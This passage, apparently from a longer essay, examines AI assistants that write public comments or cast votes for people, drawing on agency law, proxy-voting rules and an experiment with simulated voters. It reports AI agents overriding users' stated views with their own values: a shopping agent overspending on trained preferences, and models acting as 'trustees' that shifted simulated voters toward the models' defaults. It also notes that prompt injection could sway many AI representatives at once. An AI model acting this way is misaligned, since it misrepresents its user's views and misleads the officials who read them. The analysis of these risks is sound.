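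In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier instead of $75 for the post. The boss never mentioned price, but the urgency probably makes the choice reasonable.

By the same reasoning, the boat owner's assistant may find the docket number, complete the form, cite the clause that sets the closing date and phrase her point about bookings in the agency's terms. These steps all serve an end she stated. Taking a position on the catch limit would serve a separate end, and she may even favour a lower limit because she wants there to be fish next year.

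It is harder to decide whether the assistant may add arguments the user did not give, such as that an early closure would hurt hotels in the port. If she wants to defeat the proposal, the argument is incidental to that objective, and a lawyer might well add it without asking. But if she wants to tell the agency what she thinks, the assistant has no authority to say that she is worried about hotels. Agency law developed largely around commerce, where principals mostly care about the result. In a civic submission, the user may also want to convey her own reasons, so the assistant should find out which objective she has before adding arguments.

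Kolt notes that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification and may not exploit a gap in its instructions to serve itself or a third party without the principal's consent. Principals allow agents discretion partly because asking takes time and effort. But an assistant can usually reach its user by message in seconds, and comment periods often last weeks, so a guess that would be reasonable for the office worker with the document may not be for the assistant.

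### Loyalty, care, obedience and information

A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Among other things, the Restatement forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party for acting on the principal's behalf or to use the principal's confidential information for someone else. The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent first discloses the facts that would reasonably affect that decision.

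Agency law sets a demanding standard for companies that run letter-writing campaigns. A platform that writes emails for residents but is paid by an industry client serves both. If it were the residents' agent, it would have to tell them who was paying, since some might then decline to sign. But a court might well find that it was only the client's agent. An assistant's developer can adopt the stricter rule anyway and tell users when anyone else has paid to shape what the assistant writes.

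Disloyalty can also be hard to see. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent told to buy a record player for under $450. It pays $350 when an identical one costs $300 elsewhere, because the more expensive shop opposes animal cruelty, a value from the agent's training. The agent followed its instructions, but the user lost $50. Similarly, an assistant told to oppose the salmon closure might do so but fill most of the comment with arguments it favours itself. The assistant's developer may also have a stake in the outcome. If a user wants strict rules for data centres and the developer would have to obey them, she ought to know that.

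The duty of care requires the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and more from an agent with special skills. For an assistant, that means checking the deadline, confirming that the clause it cites exists and making sure the filing went through. The duty of obedience requires it to stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions. If the boat owner wants her boat's name left out, the assistant should leave it out, even if that weakens the comment. She cannot authorise a second comment in her deckhand's name, because only he can agree to that.

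An agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. The boat owner would want to know that the agency will publish her name, or that the proposal exempts boats as small as hers. Kolt points out that nobody can confidently say what an AI system "knows", which makes this duty awkward to apply to software. A developer can avoid most of the difficulty by having the assistant report anything in the documents it opened that is relevant to the user's position.

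### Approval after the event

Agency law lets a person adopt an act that someone did in her name without authority. This is called ratification, and it usually makes the act count as authorised from the start. She can ratify expressly or through conduct that shows she accepts the act. But ratification does not bind her if she lacked knowledge of the material facts without realising it. She must also accept or reject a single act as a whole.

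Few of the notices an assistant might send after filing would meet this test. A user who reads "I filed three objections for you this week" learns almost nothing about what she is supposedly approving, so her silence proves little. A notice that contained the full text and marked every position the assistant had supplied would show her what she was being asked to ratify. If she disagreed with one paragraph, she would have to correct or withdraw the comment, because she could not ratify only the rest.

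Someone who approves despite suspecting that she is missing something may bear the risk. If a user reads one page of a four-page comment and clicks "approve," the comment could therefore be legally hers even if it misstates her views. Ratification can also come too late to be fair to others, so a public body might reasonably refuse an approval that arrives after the comment deadline. These rules suggest that if the Californian who lets her assistant object every week without showing her later approves an objection, her approval would help to make it her own engagement only if she knew what it contained.

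### Hidden principals and acts that nobody can delegate

Agency law classifies principals by what the third party knows about them. A principal is disclosed if the third party knows who it is, unidentified if the third party knows only that there is one, and undisclosed if the third party thinks the agent is acting for itself. When the principal is unidentified or undisclosed, the third party can generally hold the agent to the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that this gives agents a reason to reveal whom they represent.

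A public comment carries the user's name, and the reader cannot see the assistant. According to Desai and Riedl, agency law does not require anyone to disclose that an AI agent is acting, but they would train AI agents to disclose it so that others can judge what they are dealing with. Agency law is more relevant to a concealed sponsor. A campaign that puts residents' names on emails and hides the company behind the campaign resembles an agent with an undisclosed principal. But the contract remedy would not help the air regulators, because they had no contract to enforce.

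Some acts are too personal for an agent to perform at all. Under the Restatement, if the law does not allow a person to delegate an act, an agent's performance does not count as the principal's. Other laws determine which acts cannot be delegated. Commenting on a rule can be, and lawyers and trade associations routinely do it for clients. Sworn testimony cannot, because witnesses swear to what they themselves know. Voting in a public election generally cannot be delegated either, apart from the limited use of human proxies. A personal story in an ordinary comment is in between, because the assistant can write up the boat owner's account of a bad season, but she has to supply it.

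### Who answers for a false statement

Suppose the assistant drafts a comment saying that an early closure last year cost the boat owner $60,000. She never gave a figure, and she approves the comment without noticing that it includes one.

The assistant cannot be liable. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for wrongly telling a customer that a discount was available. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024. Air Canada was responsible for the mistake because it had made the chatbot available to the public.

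When an assistant files a comment, the public body will hold the user responsible first, because the comment carries her name and she told the assistant to send it. In one respect, she may be worse off than if she had hired a person. A principal can disown an act that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to perform, but if the assistant is legally her instrument, everything it does may count as her act.

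She would probably not have committed a crime. The federal law on false statements to the government covers only statements made knowingly and wilfully, which an honest oversight is not, though someone who deliberately avoided reading the draft would have a weaker defence. More likely, the agency would discount her comment once it found the error. A false accusation against a named person could be more expensive, because carelessness can be enough for a defamation claim.

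The user might then try to recover her losses from the provider. Desai and Riedl expect AI companies' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do, and they are unsure how far product liability law would help. Her case would be stronger if the company had designed the assistant to add persuasive figures. If she had supplied the false figure herself, she would be responsible. An assistant can prevent much of this by listing, before she approves, every factual claim about her that she did not provide.

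### Whether AI should come under fiduciary law

The law imposes fiduciary duties of loyalty and care on people whom others trust with power over their interests. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that AI developers owe these duties to their users. On this account, the duties arise, even without a formal appointment, when one party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. A developer gives that undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user, even if the terms of service deny it. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would therefore owe these duties to someone who has used it for months and trusted it with personal details.

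Lange also holds that a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. This matters for civic submissions because a comment that misstates its supposed author's views rarely costs that person money. A company that tuned its assistant to slant users' comments would still have wronged them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) makes a similar case by comparing conversational agents with lawyers, surgeons and investment managers.

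Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent. Agency depends on mutual consent, and software cannot consent. Human agents can also lose pay or be held liable for damages, but these penalties do not deter a program. They fear that treating software as an agent in its own right would help companies escape responsibility, as Air Canada tried to do. Kolt adds that monitoring may fail when AI agents act at great speed and scale, and that it is unclear how anyone would penalise one.

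Other scholars would apply agency law to sufficiently autonomous systems. Kolt suggests that the two views might be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. The Restatement's words "at present" leave room for this, and Kolt observes that the Restatement cites only one article, from 2000, for its position.

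The objections from consent and punishment are strong against imposing duties on software, but they do not apply to Lange's proposal, which imposes the duties on companies that can consent and be sued. Desai and Riedl themselves want developers to add loyalty to the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The main remaining dispute is whether courts should enforce that loyalty. The weak point in Lange's argument is the claim that using a chatbot is more like trusting a lawyer than buying a service. Lange acknowledges that some theorists regard fiduciary duties as default terms of a contract, and if they are right, a developer could presumably exclude those duties by contract.

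### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would impose some of these duties by statute. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It went to the Commerce Committee and was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

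The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to act for them on large online platforms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would make rules so that platforms could verify an agent's request for access and users could easily revoke their permission. Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the platforms' interfaces, though the FTC could let them register by vouching for themselves.

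The draft would give agents duties close to the Restatement's. They would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, take ordinary care, avoid benefiting at the user's expense, and keep real-time records the user could see. They could not hand their authority to another company's system without the user's specific permission. The draft is stricter than the common law in that no contract or user consent could waive these duties, whereas under the common law a principal who knows the facts can excuse a disloyal act.

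Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft bill as a consumer protection measure for e-commerce, and it would cover civic submissions only incidentally. It applies to consumer-facing communications, retail and information services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. A government comment site hardly fits that description, so agencies could keep refusing automated filings.

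The duties could still apply if an assistant sent the comment another way. An email service with enough customers would count as a large platform, and an assistant that emailed an official from the user's account would be managing her "online interactions" there. The act might therefore protect the boat owner if her assistant emailed the fisheries agency, but not if it pasted the same words into the agency's web form. Even when the act applied, it would not decide whether the comment was legally hers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address when an AI agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when one acts without authority.

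## Proxy votes: what a stand-in may decide alone

Company law and election law both deal with people who vote on someone else's behalf. In both fields, "proxy" can mean the person who casts the vote or the document that authorizes them to do so. Company law sets out when a stand-in may vote on a question their instructions don't cover. Election law either restricts who may vote on another person's behalf or forbids it altogether.

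### What a signed proxy card permits

Few shareholders in an American public company attend its annual meeting. The company sends them a proxy card that appoints someone, usually a company officer, to vote their shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, governs these cards through Rule 14a-4. In FindLaw's text of the rule, the card must list each matter "clearly and impartially" and offer boxes for approval, disapproval and abstention. In director elections, shareholders can withhold their vote from a nominee. The proxy holder must follow every choice the shareholder marks.

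According to the law firm Tucker Ellis, a proxy holder has discretionary authority in two situations. If a shareholder signs the proxy card but leaves a box empty, the proxy holder may vote on that matter, provided the card states in bold type how he will vote. If a proposal that was not on the card comes up at the meeting, he may use his own judgment, but only on a short list of matters, including proposals that reached the company too late, the minutes of the last meeting, and a replacement for a nominee who can no longer serve.

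The bold type gives the shareholder notice of the default, but the default still isn't neutral. The board usually sets it to match its own recommendations, so a vote cast from an empty box is weak evidence of what the shareholder thinks. An assistant that copied this rule could still misrepresent its user. Suppose its approval screen read, "On points you haven't mentioned, this comment supports the agency." The user would have been warned, but the comment would still attribute to her opinions she had never formed.

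The SEC may soon widen this discretion. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would let companies vote the proxies they receive on more of the proposals they leave out of their own materials. Shareholders would get a check box to refuse this for their own shares. The SEC also considered reversing the box's default and requiring a separate box for each proposal.

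### When a broker may vote without instructions

Most investors hold their shares through a broker, so the company's records list an intermediary as the owner. SEC (2009) reported that intermediaries held about 29% of securities in 1976 and roughly 85% of exchange-traded shares by the early 2000s. This growth made Rule 452, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rule from 1937, very important. The rule requires brokers to send investors the meeting materials and ask for instructions. If an investor has not answered by the tenth day before the meeting, the broker may vote her shares on routine matters. Mergers, contested questions and anything that may substantially affect shareholders' rights are not routine.

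Suppose an investor owns 100 shares and gives instructions on the first two of a meeting's four items, but leaves the other two blank. The table compares what happens if she holds the shares through a broker, whose form states no default for blanks, and if she holds them in her own name and signs the company's card.

| Item | Her instruction | Through a broker | By signed proxy card |
|---|---|---|---|
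| Re-elect a director | For | 100 for | 100 for |
| Approve executives' pay | Against | 100 against | 100 against |
| Confirm the auditor (routine) | None | Broker may vote the 100 shares as it chooses | 100 for, the default on the card |
| Climate proposal that the board opposes (contested) | None | No vote | 100 against, the default on the card |

On the climate proposal, the same silence produces no vote in one case and 100 votes against in the other. If a proposal needs a majority of all existing shares, even an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against.

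The list of routine matters has shrunk. Brokers could once vote in director elections that had no rival candidate. Then investors began "just vote no" campaigns, which urged shareholders to withhold votes from the board's nominees without proposing anyone else. The exchange did not treat these as contests, so brokers kept voting. Several commenters told the SEC that brokers tended to side with management, and some critics believed broker votes had saved directors who would otherwise have lost. The SEC approved ending the practice for most companies from January 2010.

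Congress then removed executive pay from the list. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2010) quotes a Senate report's principle that "final vote tallies should reflect the wishes of the beneficial owners", meaning the investors, not their brokers. NYSE (2012) stopped brokers from voting without instructions on several corporate governance changes, such as requiring directors to win a majority.

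Together, the two rules let a stand-in act on silence only when little is at stake or the stand-in has announced the default beforehand. Rule 452 also requires the broker to ask first. If an assistant has never raised a point with its user, her silence on it is weaker evidence than that of an investor who ignored a request for instructions.

If a user doesn't answer an assistant's question about a disputed point, the assistant can leave that point out of the submission, as a broker does with a contested item. The history of director elections suggests that a fixed list of harmless topics is risky, because a topic can become contested later. An assistant should check whether people disagree about a point before treating it as routine.

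Investment advisers have more freedom. An adviser with voting authority can vote on a disputed merger without asking the client. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* says the adviser must reasonably understand the client's objectives, vote in the client's best interest, and get informed consent to any conflict of interest. Advisers may also decline to vote. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that firms running index funds may stop voting or abstain. The guidance also accepts pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors decide, and mirror voting, in which the adviser votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

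### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Under Rule 14a-4, a proxy card can cover only one meeting, which seems to rule out standing delegation. In September 2025, however, SEC staff told Exxon Mobil that they would not recommend enforcement action if it let individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025), the staff relied on several safeguards. Shareholders must opt in, can opt out, receive a yearly reminder, and can override the instruction for an upcoming meeting.

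Goldman Sachs and Tesla received similar letters in September 2026, and the staff extended Tesla's to any company that runs its programme the same way. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, explains that these programmes appeal to companies because individual investors who vote tend to support management, but individuals vote at a rate of about 30%, against roughly 77% for institutions. At Goldman in 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for two executives, while holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote.

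Two shareholder groups, As You Sow and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), asked the SEC to withdraw the Exxon letter, according to ICCR's *Request for Reconsideration and Rescission of No-Action Letter* (2025). The investor James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted shareholders to be able to give instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection. In October 2026 SEC staff replied that companies need not offer an instruction to vote against the board, but that a programme could, with some caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations.

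McRitchie's design would represent shareholders better, but it would be harder to carry out. "Vote with the board" leaves almost nothing to interpret, because the board publishes its recommendations. "Protect the climate" requires someone to decide what each proposal would do to the climate. An assistant with a standing instruction to oppose cuts in public services has the same difficulty. Yearly reminders and a chance to override each submission would help only if the user notices when something important is coming. Tesla won its approval ahead of a possible vote on a merger with SpaceX (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*). Shareholders whose standing instruction covered mergers would have to override it if they disagreed with the board.

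### Proxies and helpers in public elections

In Great Britain, voters who can't get to the polling station, for example due to illness, work or travel, may appoint a proxy. One person can act for up to four voters, but any beyond two must live overseas or serve in the armed forces. France lets any voter appoint another voter without giving a reason. A French proxy can act for at most two voters, only one of whom may be in France. In both countries, voters can still vote in person if they arrive before their proxy has voted.

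A voter's proxy has far more practical freedom than someone holding a shareholder's proxy card. The voter tells him privately what she wants, he marks a secret ballot, and she can't check what he did. If she forgot to mention a second contest on the same day, nothing stops him from choosing for her. British and French law control who can be a proxy and how many votes he can cast, but the voter has to trust him to follow her wishes.

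Other countries require a personal vote. German federal election law forbids a representative to vote in a voter's place, and Italy's constitution describes the vote as personal, equal, free and secret. American states generally don't allow proxies in public elections either. A postal vote can still be personal because the voter makes the choices.

American law allows help with marking the ballot. Under Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress added in 1982, voters who need assistance because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write may choose anyone to help them except their employer or its agent, or an officer or agent of their union. The helper can read the ballot aloud and mark it as the voter directs. If the voter expresses no choice in a contest, the helper should leave it blank. Many polling places also have machines that read out the options and mark the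 voter's selections, so the law already accepts software as long as it only records the voter's choices.

A power of attorney can let a daughter sell her father's house or vote his shares, but in the United States it generally doesn't let her cast his ballot. In England and Wales, nothing in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 permits anyone to make a voting decision for another person. Even a daughter who knows how her father voted for fifty years can't cast his vote once he is unable to choose.

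### Why the vote is personal

A ban on delegation protects the secret ballot. Someone who pays for a vote wants proof that he got it, and a voter alone in a booth can't easily provide any. If delegation were freely available, the buyer could have himself appointed as the voter's proxy. Coercion could work the same way in a family or a care home, where the person offering to handle the ballot may also control the voter's money. Delegation also threatens equality, because a person who collects many proxies has many votes in practice. Britain and France accept some of these risks so that people who can't attend can still vote, and their caps limit how much power one proxy can gather.

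These reasons are weaker in company votes. Investors can buy more shares and get more votes, so the system was never meant to give each person an equal say.

They also apply only partly to civic submissions. Secrecy and equal voting power matter less for a comment, which is usually signed and is not a vote. Coercion still matters, because an employer could give its staff an assistant for writing to the council and then read or steer what they write. A user should be able to write to a public body through an assistant that her employer doesn't control, and Section 208's exclusion of employers is a good precedent for this.

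### Proposals to give every citizen an AI proxy

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which software agents could represent citizens on individual policies. Few voters agree with every policy a party offers, and the agents would give them some of the control of direct democracy without requiring them to study every bill. The Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero describes tested one part of this idea, predicting people's preferences. Combining the models' predictions with a random sample of participants also improved estimates of what the whole group preferred. A government could use this method to improve polling without letting software vote for anyone.

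Lavi (2025) goes further in *One Person, One Bot* and proposes that AI agents vote on legislation. Each citizen would have an agent trained on her opinions, moral intuitions and spending preferences. She would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on any bill. Lavi presents no experiment and makes the proposal conditional on solving problems such as bias and invented facts.

Lavi responds to the worry about secrecy by arguing that armies and banks also depend on digital systems and manage to protect them. Lavi adds that people now care less about political privacy, and would need it less if power were spread widely. Neither reply addresses vote buying. Banks keep outsiders away from their records, but a secret ballot must also stop voters from proving how they voted, and an agent's settings and voting history could provide that proof. People who post their politics online still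 choose what to reveal, and can vote differently in the booth.

Lavi responds to the worry that manipulated or extreme opinion would turn directly into law by saying that constitutions already limit what majorities can do, and that the model would need separate procedures for different levels of legislation. Citizens might also choose which sources inform their agents. Lavi is least confident about power, since the people who would have to build the system would lose power if it worked. Lavi answers this with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that developing the model gives it at least a small chance of adoption. That justifies research but doesn't explain how to stop whoever runs the agents from influencing them. The company behind a popular model could influence millions of votes, whereas a British proxy can cast votes for at most four other people.

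### AI representatives for shareholders

A company vote is a more cautious place to try the idea. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI representatives for people who invest through mutual funds, where the fund's manager normally votes the shares. Some managers already let investors choose among ready-made voting policies. The paper cites a pilot at Vanguard, a large fund manager, in which only 2% of eligible investors took part. Vanguard (2026) reports that participation has since risen more than sixfold, to over half a million investors, though they still have to choose a ready-made policy.

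Under the plan, an investor would answer questions about her background and her views, including open questions about her reasons. A language model would then estimate the probability that she would support each proposal. The fund would multiply each investor's probability by her share of the fund's money and add up the results. It could split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

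Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each person's probability to a yes or a no before counting, and this choice can reverse the result. Suppose one investor owns 40% of a fund and two others own 30% each. The model estimates a 90% chance that the first supports a merger and a 40% chance for each of the others. Without rounding, support is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12, or 60%. With rounding, the first investor counts as a yes and the others as noes, so support is 40%. A fund that votes with the majority would therefore approve the merger without rounding and reject it with rounding. The outcome depends on how the two uncertain guesses are counted. Under Rule 452, a broker without instructions could not vote on a merger at all.

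Fulay and colleagues propose collecting investors' real votes on past proposals to check the predictions, and then running pilots with fund managers, but they did not run an experiment themselves. Companies have begun to use AI for proxy voting in less personal ways. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for its American votes and rely on an in-house AI tool that makes recommendations to its portfolio managers. The tool helps professionals decide how to vote but doesn't represent individual investors.

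Several of the legal objections are weaker here. Votes already depend on money, and an investor who ignores her fund's votes has little influence to lose. Fulay and colleagues make this point in reply to the fear that people with AI representatives would disengage. They add that an agent could draw investors in by explaining surprising votes and pointing out proposals they care about. Investors would get notice of each decision and the reasons for it, and could correct the agent. But that notice would have to arrive before the meeting to protect an investor as well as an override in Exxon's programme does.

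Their description of AI representatives as "incorruptible" is harder to accept. Gudiño-Rosero also studied how well prompt injection, which is text written to change a model's behaviour, could shift AI-assisted deliberation. Supporters and opponents of a shareholder proposal write the material that voters read. If thousands of representatives used the same model, one carefully worded paragraph might influence all of them.

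Fulay and colleagues describe their representatives as delegates, but they also hope that later versions could predict how an investor would vote with more time and knowledge. This would change what the investor authorises. She can tell the agent that it got her present opinion wrong, but she can't easily check a claim about what she would think after a month of study. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the agent show her its predicted conclusion and let her accept or reject it. If she answers before the vote, she has given an instruction, and the agent no longer has to act on her silence.

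## Delegate or trustee: an experiment with simulated voters

An AI representative that votes as its investor would after a month of study is acting as a trustee, because it judges what she ought to think instead of repeating her opinion. The dispute over whether representatives may do this is at least 250 years old, but it began with elected politicians, and not all of its arguments apply to software.

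### Burke, Madison and later theorists

In November 1774, one of Bristol's two newly elected members of Parliament told the voters that their instructions should bind him. The other, Edmund Burke, disagreed. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he argued that a representative owes constituents his judgment as well as his work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgment to suit their views.

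Burke conceded that the voters' will should prevail if government were purely a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason. Members of Parliament heard the arguments, so voters who fixed their member's vote in advance would be deciding before the discussion, and perhaps 300 miles away from it. Burke also saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. A member therefore had to put the general good ahead of a hasty opinion among voters in Bristol.

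The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* names James Madison as the thinker most strongly associated with the delegate view, because he described representative government as a "delegation of the government" to a few elected citizens. But the passage, from *Federalist 10* (1787), fits that view badly. Madison goes on to say that elected representatives will "refine and enlarge the public views", which sounds more like the work of trustees.

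In *The Concept of Representation*, Pitkin (1967) argued that both sides are partly right. If a representative ignores what people want, those people are not really present in the decision. But doing what they would do is not enough either. Suppose a man attends a financial conference in place of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would panic and choose badly, and nobody thinks his stand-in should do the same. Pitkin concluded that a representative must act in the principal's interest, but in a way the principal does not object to. Pitkin also noticed that Burke assumed interests were objective facts, which a capable person could discover without asking the people who had them.

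Later theorists broke the dispute into parts. Jane Mansbridge described "gyroscopic" representatives, who follow their own beliefs. Voters can still get what they want by choosing someone who shares their beliefs, and they then need to monitor that person less. Mansbridge still expects these representatives to explain themselves, ideally through what she calls deliberative accountability, in which representatives and voters ask and answer each other's questions to check that they still agree.

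*Representation Rethought* (Rehfeld, 2009) separates three questions that are combined in the distinction between delegate and trustee: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment he relies on, and how much he responds to the threat of sanctions. Each question has two basic answers, so there are eight types of representative instead of two.

### Burke's argument applied to an assistant

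Most of Burke's reasons do not apply to an assistant. It represents one user, so it does not have to balance her good against that of other constituents. It does not sit in an assembly that makes the decision. Distance no longer matters much, because the assistant can put a new argument to its user within seconds of reading it.

Even Burke told the voters in his speech that "To deliver an opinion, is the right of all men," and that a representative should always be glad to hear his constituents' opinions. A comment on a proposed rule is such an opinion. The officials who read it do the judging, and to judge well they need to know what people think. If assistants replace their users' opinions with better-informed ones, the officials don't get the information they asked for.

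Burke also spoke and voted under his own name. Voters could see what he had done and hold it against him, and in 1780 he gave up the Bristol seat when he saw he would lose it. An assistant that wrote as a trustee would publish its own judgment under its user's name, usually in the first person. If it writes "I support the toll" for someone who opposes it, the sentence is false, even if the toll would benefit her.

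Mansbridge's alternative, choosing a representative who already agrees with you, would be difficult too. People choose an assistant because it writes well or came with their phone, and few know its views on planning law. Rehfeld's question about sanctions has a more encouraging answer, because a user can correct her assistant or switch it off at any time, provided she sees what it writes.

Burke's argument from knowledge is harder to dismiss. An assistant may have read all 300 pages of a proposal and much of the research behind it, while its user has read only a headline. That could justify some trust in the assistant's judgment, provided it can tell what is good for her.

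### One hundred invented voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in an experiment at MIT. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One is Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager at a San Diego technology firm who plays in a local soccer league and cares about immigration reform.

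Ten of the proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or regulating abortion more strictly. The other five concerned topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination. Each proposal had a counterpart that took the opposite position, which helps to distinguish a model's support for a proposal from a general tendency to say yes.

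GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted in three ways. For a model's default vote, the researchers gave it no biography and asked whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. For a delegate vote, they gave it a biography and asked how that person would vote. For a trustee vote, they asked it to score, from 0 to 100, how well the person would fare if the proposal passed and if it failed. A formula turned the scores into a vote.

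The researchers used two formulas. In the discounting method, the model scores six consecutive five-year periods, and a number α between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of the later ones:

$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}\,u_{\text{yes},t}$$

The same sum gives the value of a no vote, and the trustee votes yes if $U_{\text{yes}}$ is larger. A higher α gives the long term more weight here. The last five years count for nothing when α is 0 and as much as the first five when α is 1.

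In the short/long method, the model gives just one short-term score and one long-term score for each option:

$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha)=\alpha\,u_{\text{short,yes}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long,yes}}$$

**A low α favours the long term here**, because α is the weight on the short-term score.

Suppose a city proposes a road toll to pay for a rail line, and the voter is a plumber who drives to every job. The scores in this example are invented. The model predicts that the toll will hurt the plumber at first and help later as traffic thins, so it scores a yes vote at 30, 40, 55, 65, 70 and 70 over the six periods. It scores a no vote at 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 40. For the short/long method, it scores a yes at 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no at 60 and 40.

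| α | Discounting method | Short/long method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes 34.6, no 66.0: votes no | Yes 66, no 42: votes yes |
| 0.9 | Yes 245.2, no 232.7: votes yes | Yes 34, no 58: votes no |

The plumber's vote depends entirely on α. Under discounting, it changes from no to yes at about 0.84, and his biography gives no basis for placing him on either side of that value. Someone has to decide how much his comfort now should count against his comfort in 25 years, and in the experiment the researchers decided.

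The published charts are also harder to read because α runs in opposite directions in the two methods. The charts average both methods along a single α axis, which makes sense only if Fulay and colleagues first reversed one of the scales, and they do not mention doing so. Their description of the results is clearer because it refers to trustees weighted "towards long-term interests".

### What happened to the votes

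On the contested proposals, trustee votes weighted towards the long term agreed with the model's default much more often than delegate votes did. The table gives the share of votes that matched the default. The figures for groups of voters are averages across the four models.

| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
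| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% of delegate votes to 92% of trustee votes. The models' defaults favoured more immigration and leaned liberal on contested issues in general.

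The average shift came entirely from Republican profiles, since Democratic profiles moved slightly the other way. The models put the two parties 73 points apart when acting as delegates, but only 24 points apart when acting as trustees. A public body that received comments from such trustees would conclude that Americans mostly agree about immigration and healthcare.

The same shift occurred on topics where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Across the five consensus topics, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% among Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% among low-income profiles. Fulay and colleagues consider this a benefit of the trustee role and the shift on contested topics a drawback.

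But in both cases the models seem to have replaced the person's view with their own. That improves a vote only if the model is right. A trustee would therefore have to know which issues are settled before it could safely overrule anyone, and people who reject the expert view on vaccines also tend to deny that the matter is settled.

The shift varied by model and issue. Claude Sonnet's trustee votes moved away from its default on raising the minimum wage, and Claude Haiku's did so strongly on considering race and gender in hiring. GPT-4o mini was erratic, and its agreement with the experts on higher tariffs fell from 64% to 3%. The two larger models generally showed a bigger gap between the roles than the smaller ones. Fulay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to steer, or more biased.

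### Beliefs, benefits and the default

One published example suggests that long-term thinking did not always cause the change in vote. Margaret Anne Thompson is a staunch Republican in poor health who helps support her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored a yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no at 50 and 40. Yes wins at every value of α, so her vote changed because GPT-4o was estimating what she would gain rather than predicting what she believed.

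In another example, the weight given to the long term did affect the vote. For Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents, Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term. It scored keeping the present system at 75 and 50. She votes yes only if the long term gets more than half the weight.

Some of the shift among poorer voters may reflect their material interests, which the trustee prompts were designed to serve, since pensions, housing and healthcare programmes often do benefit people with little money. The experiment cannot separate this from bias, because the same model estimates the benefits and supplies the default. A model that predicts universal healthcare will make people healthier will tend to call the policy good for society and good for Maria. Nobody checked either claim against an outside measure of welfare.

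The default is also less reliable than a single percentage suggests. Claude Sonnet answered no both to raising the minimum wage and to keeping or lowering it. It also answered no to both wordings on genetically modified food, although Fulay and colleagues report that every model's default matched the expert consensus. A model that rejects both a proposal and its opposite may be responding to the phrasing.

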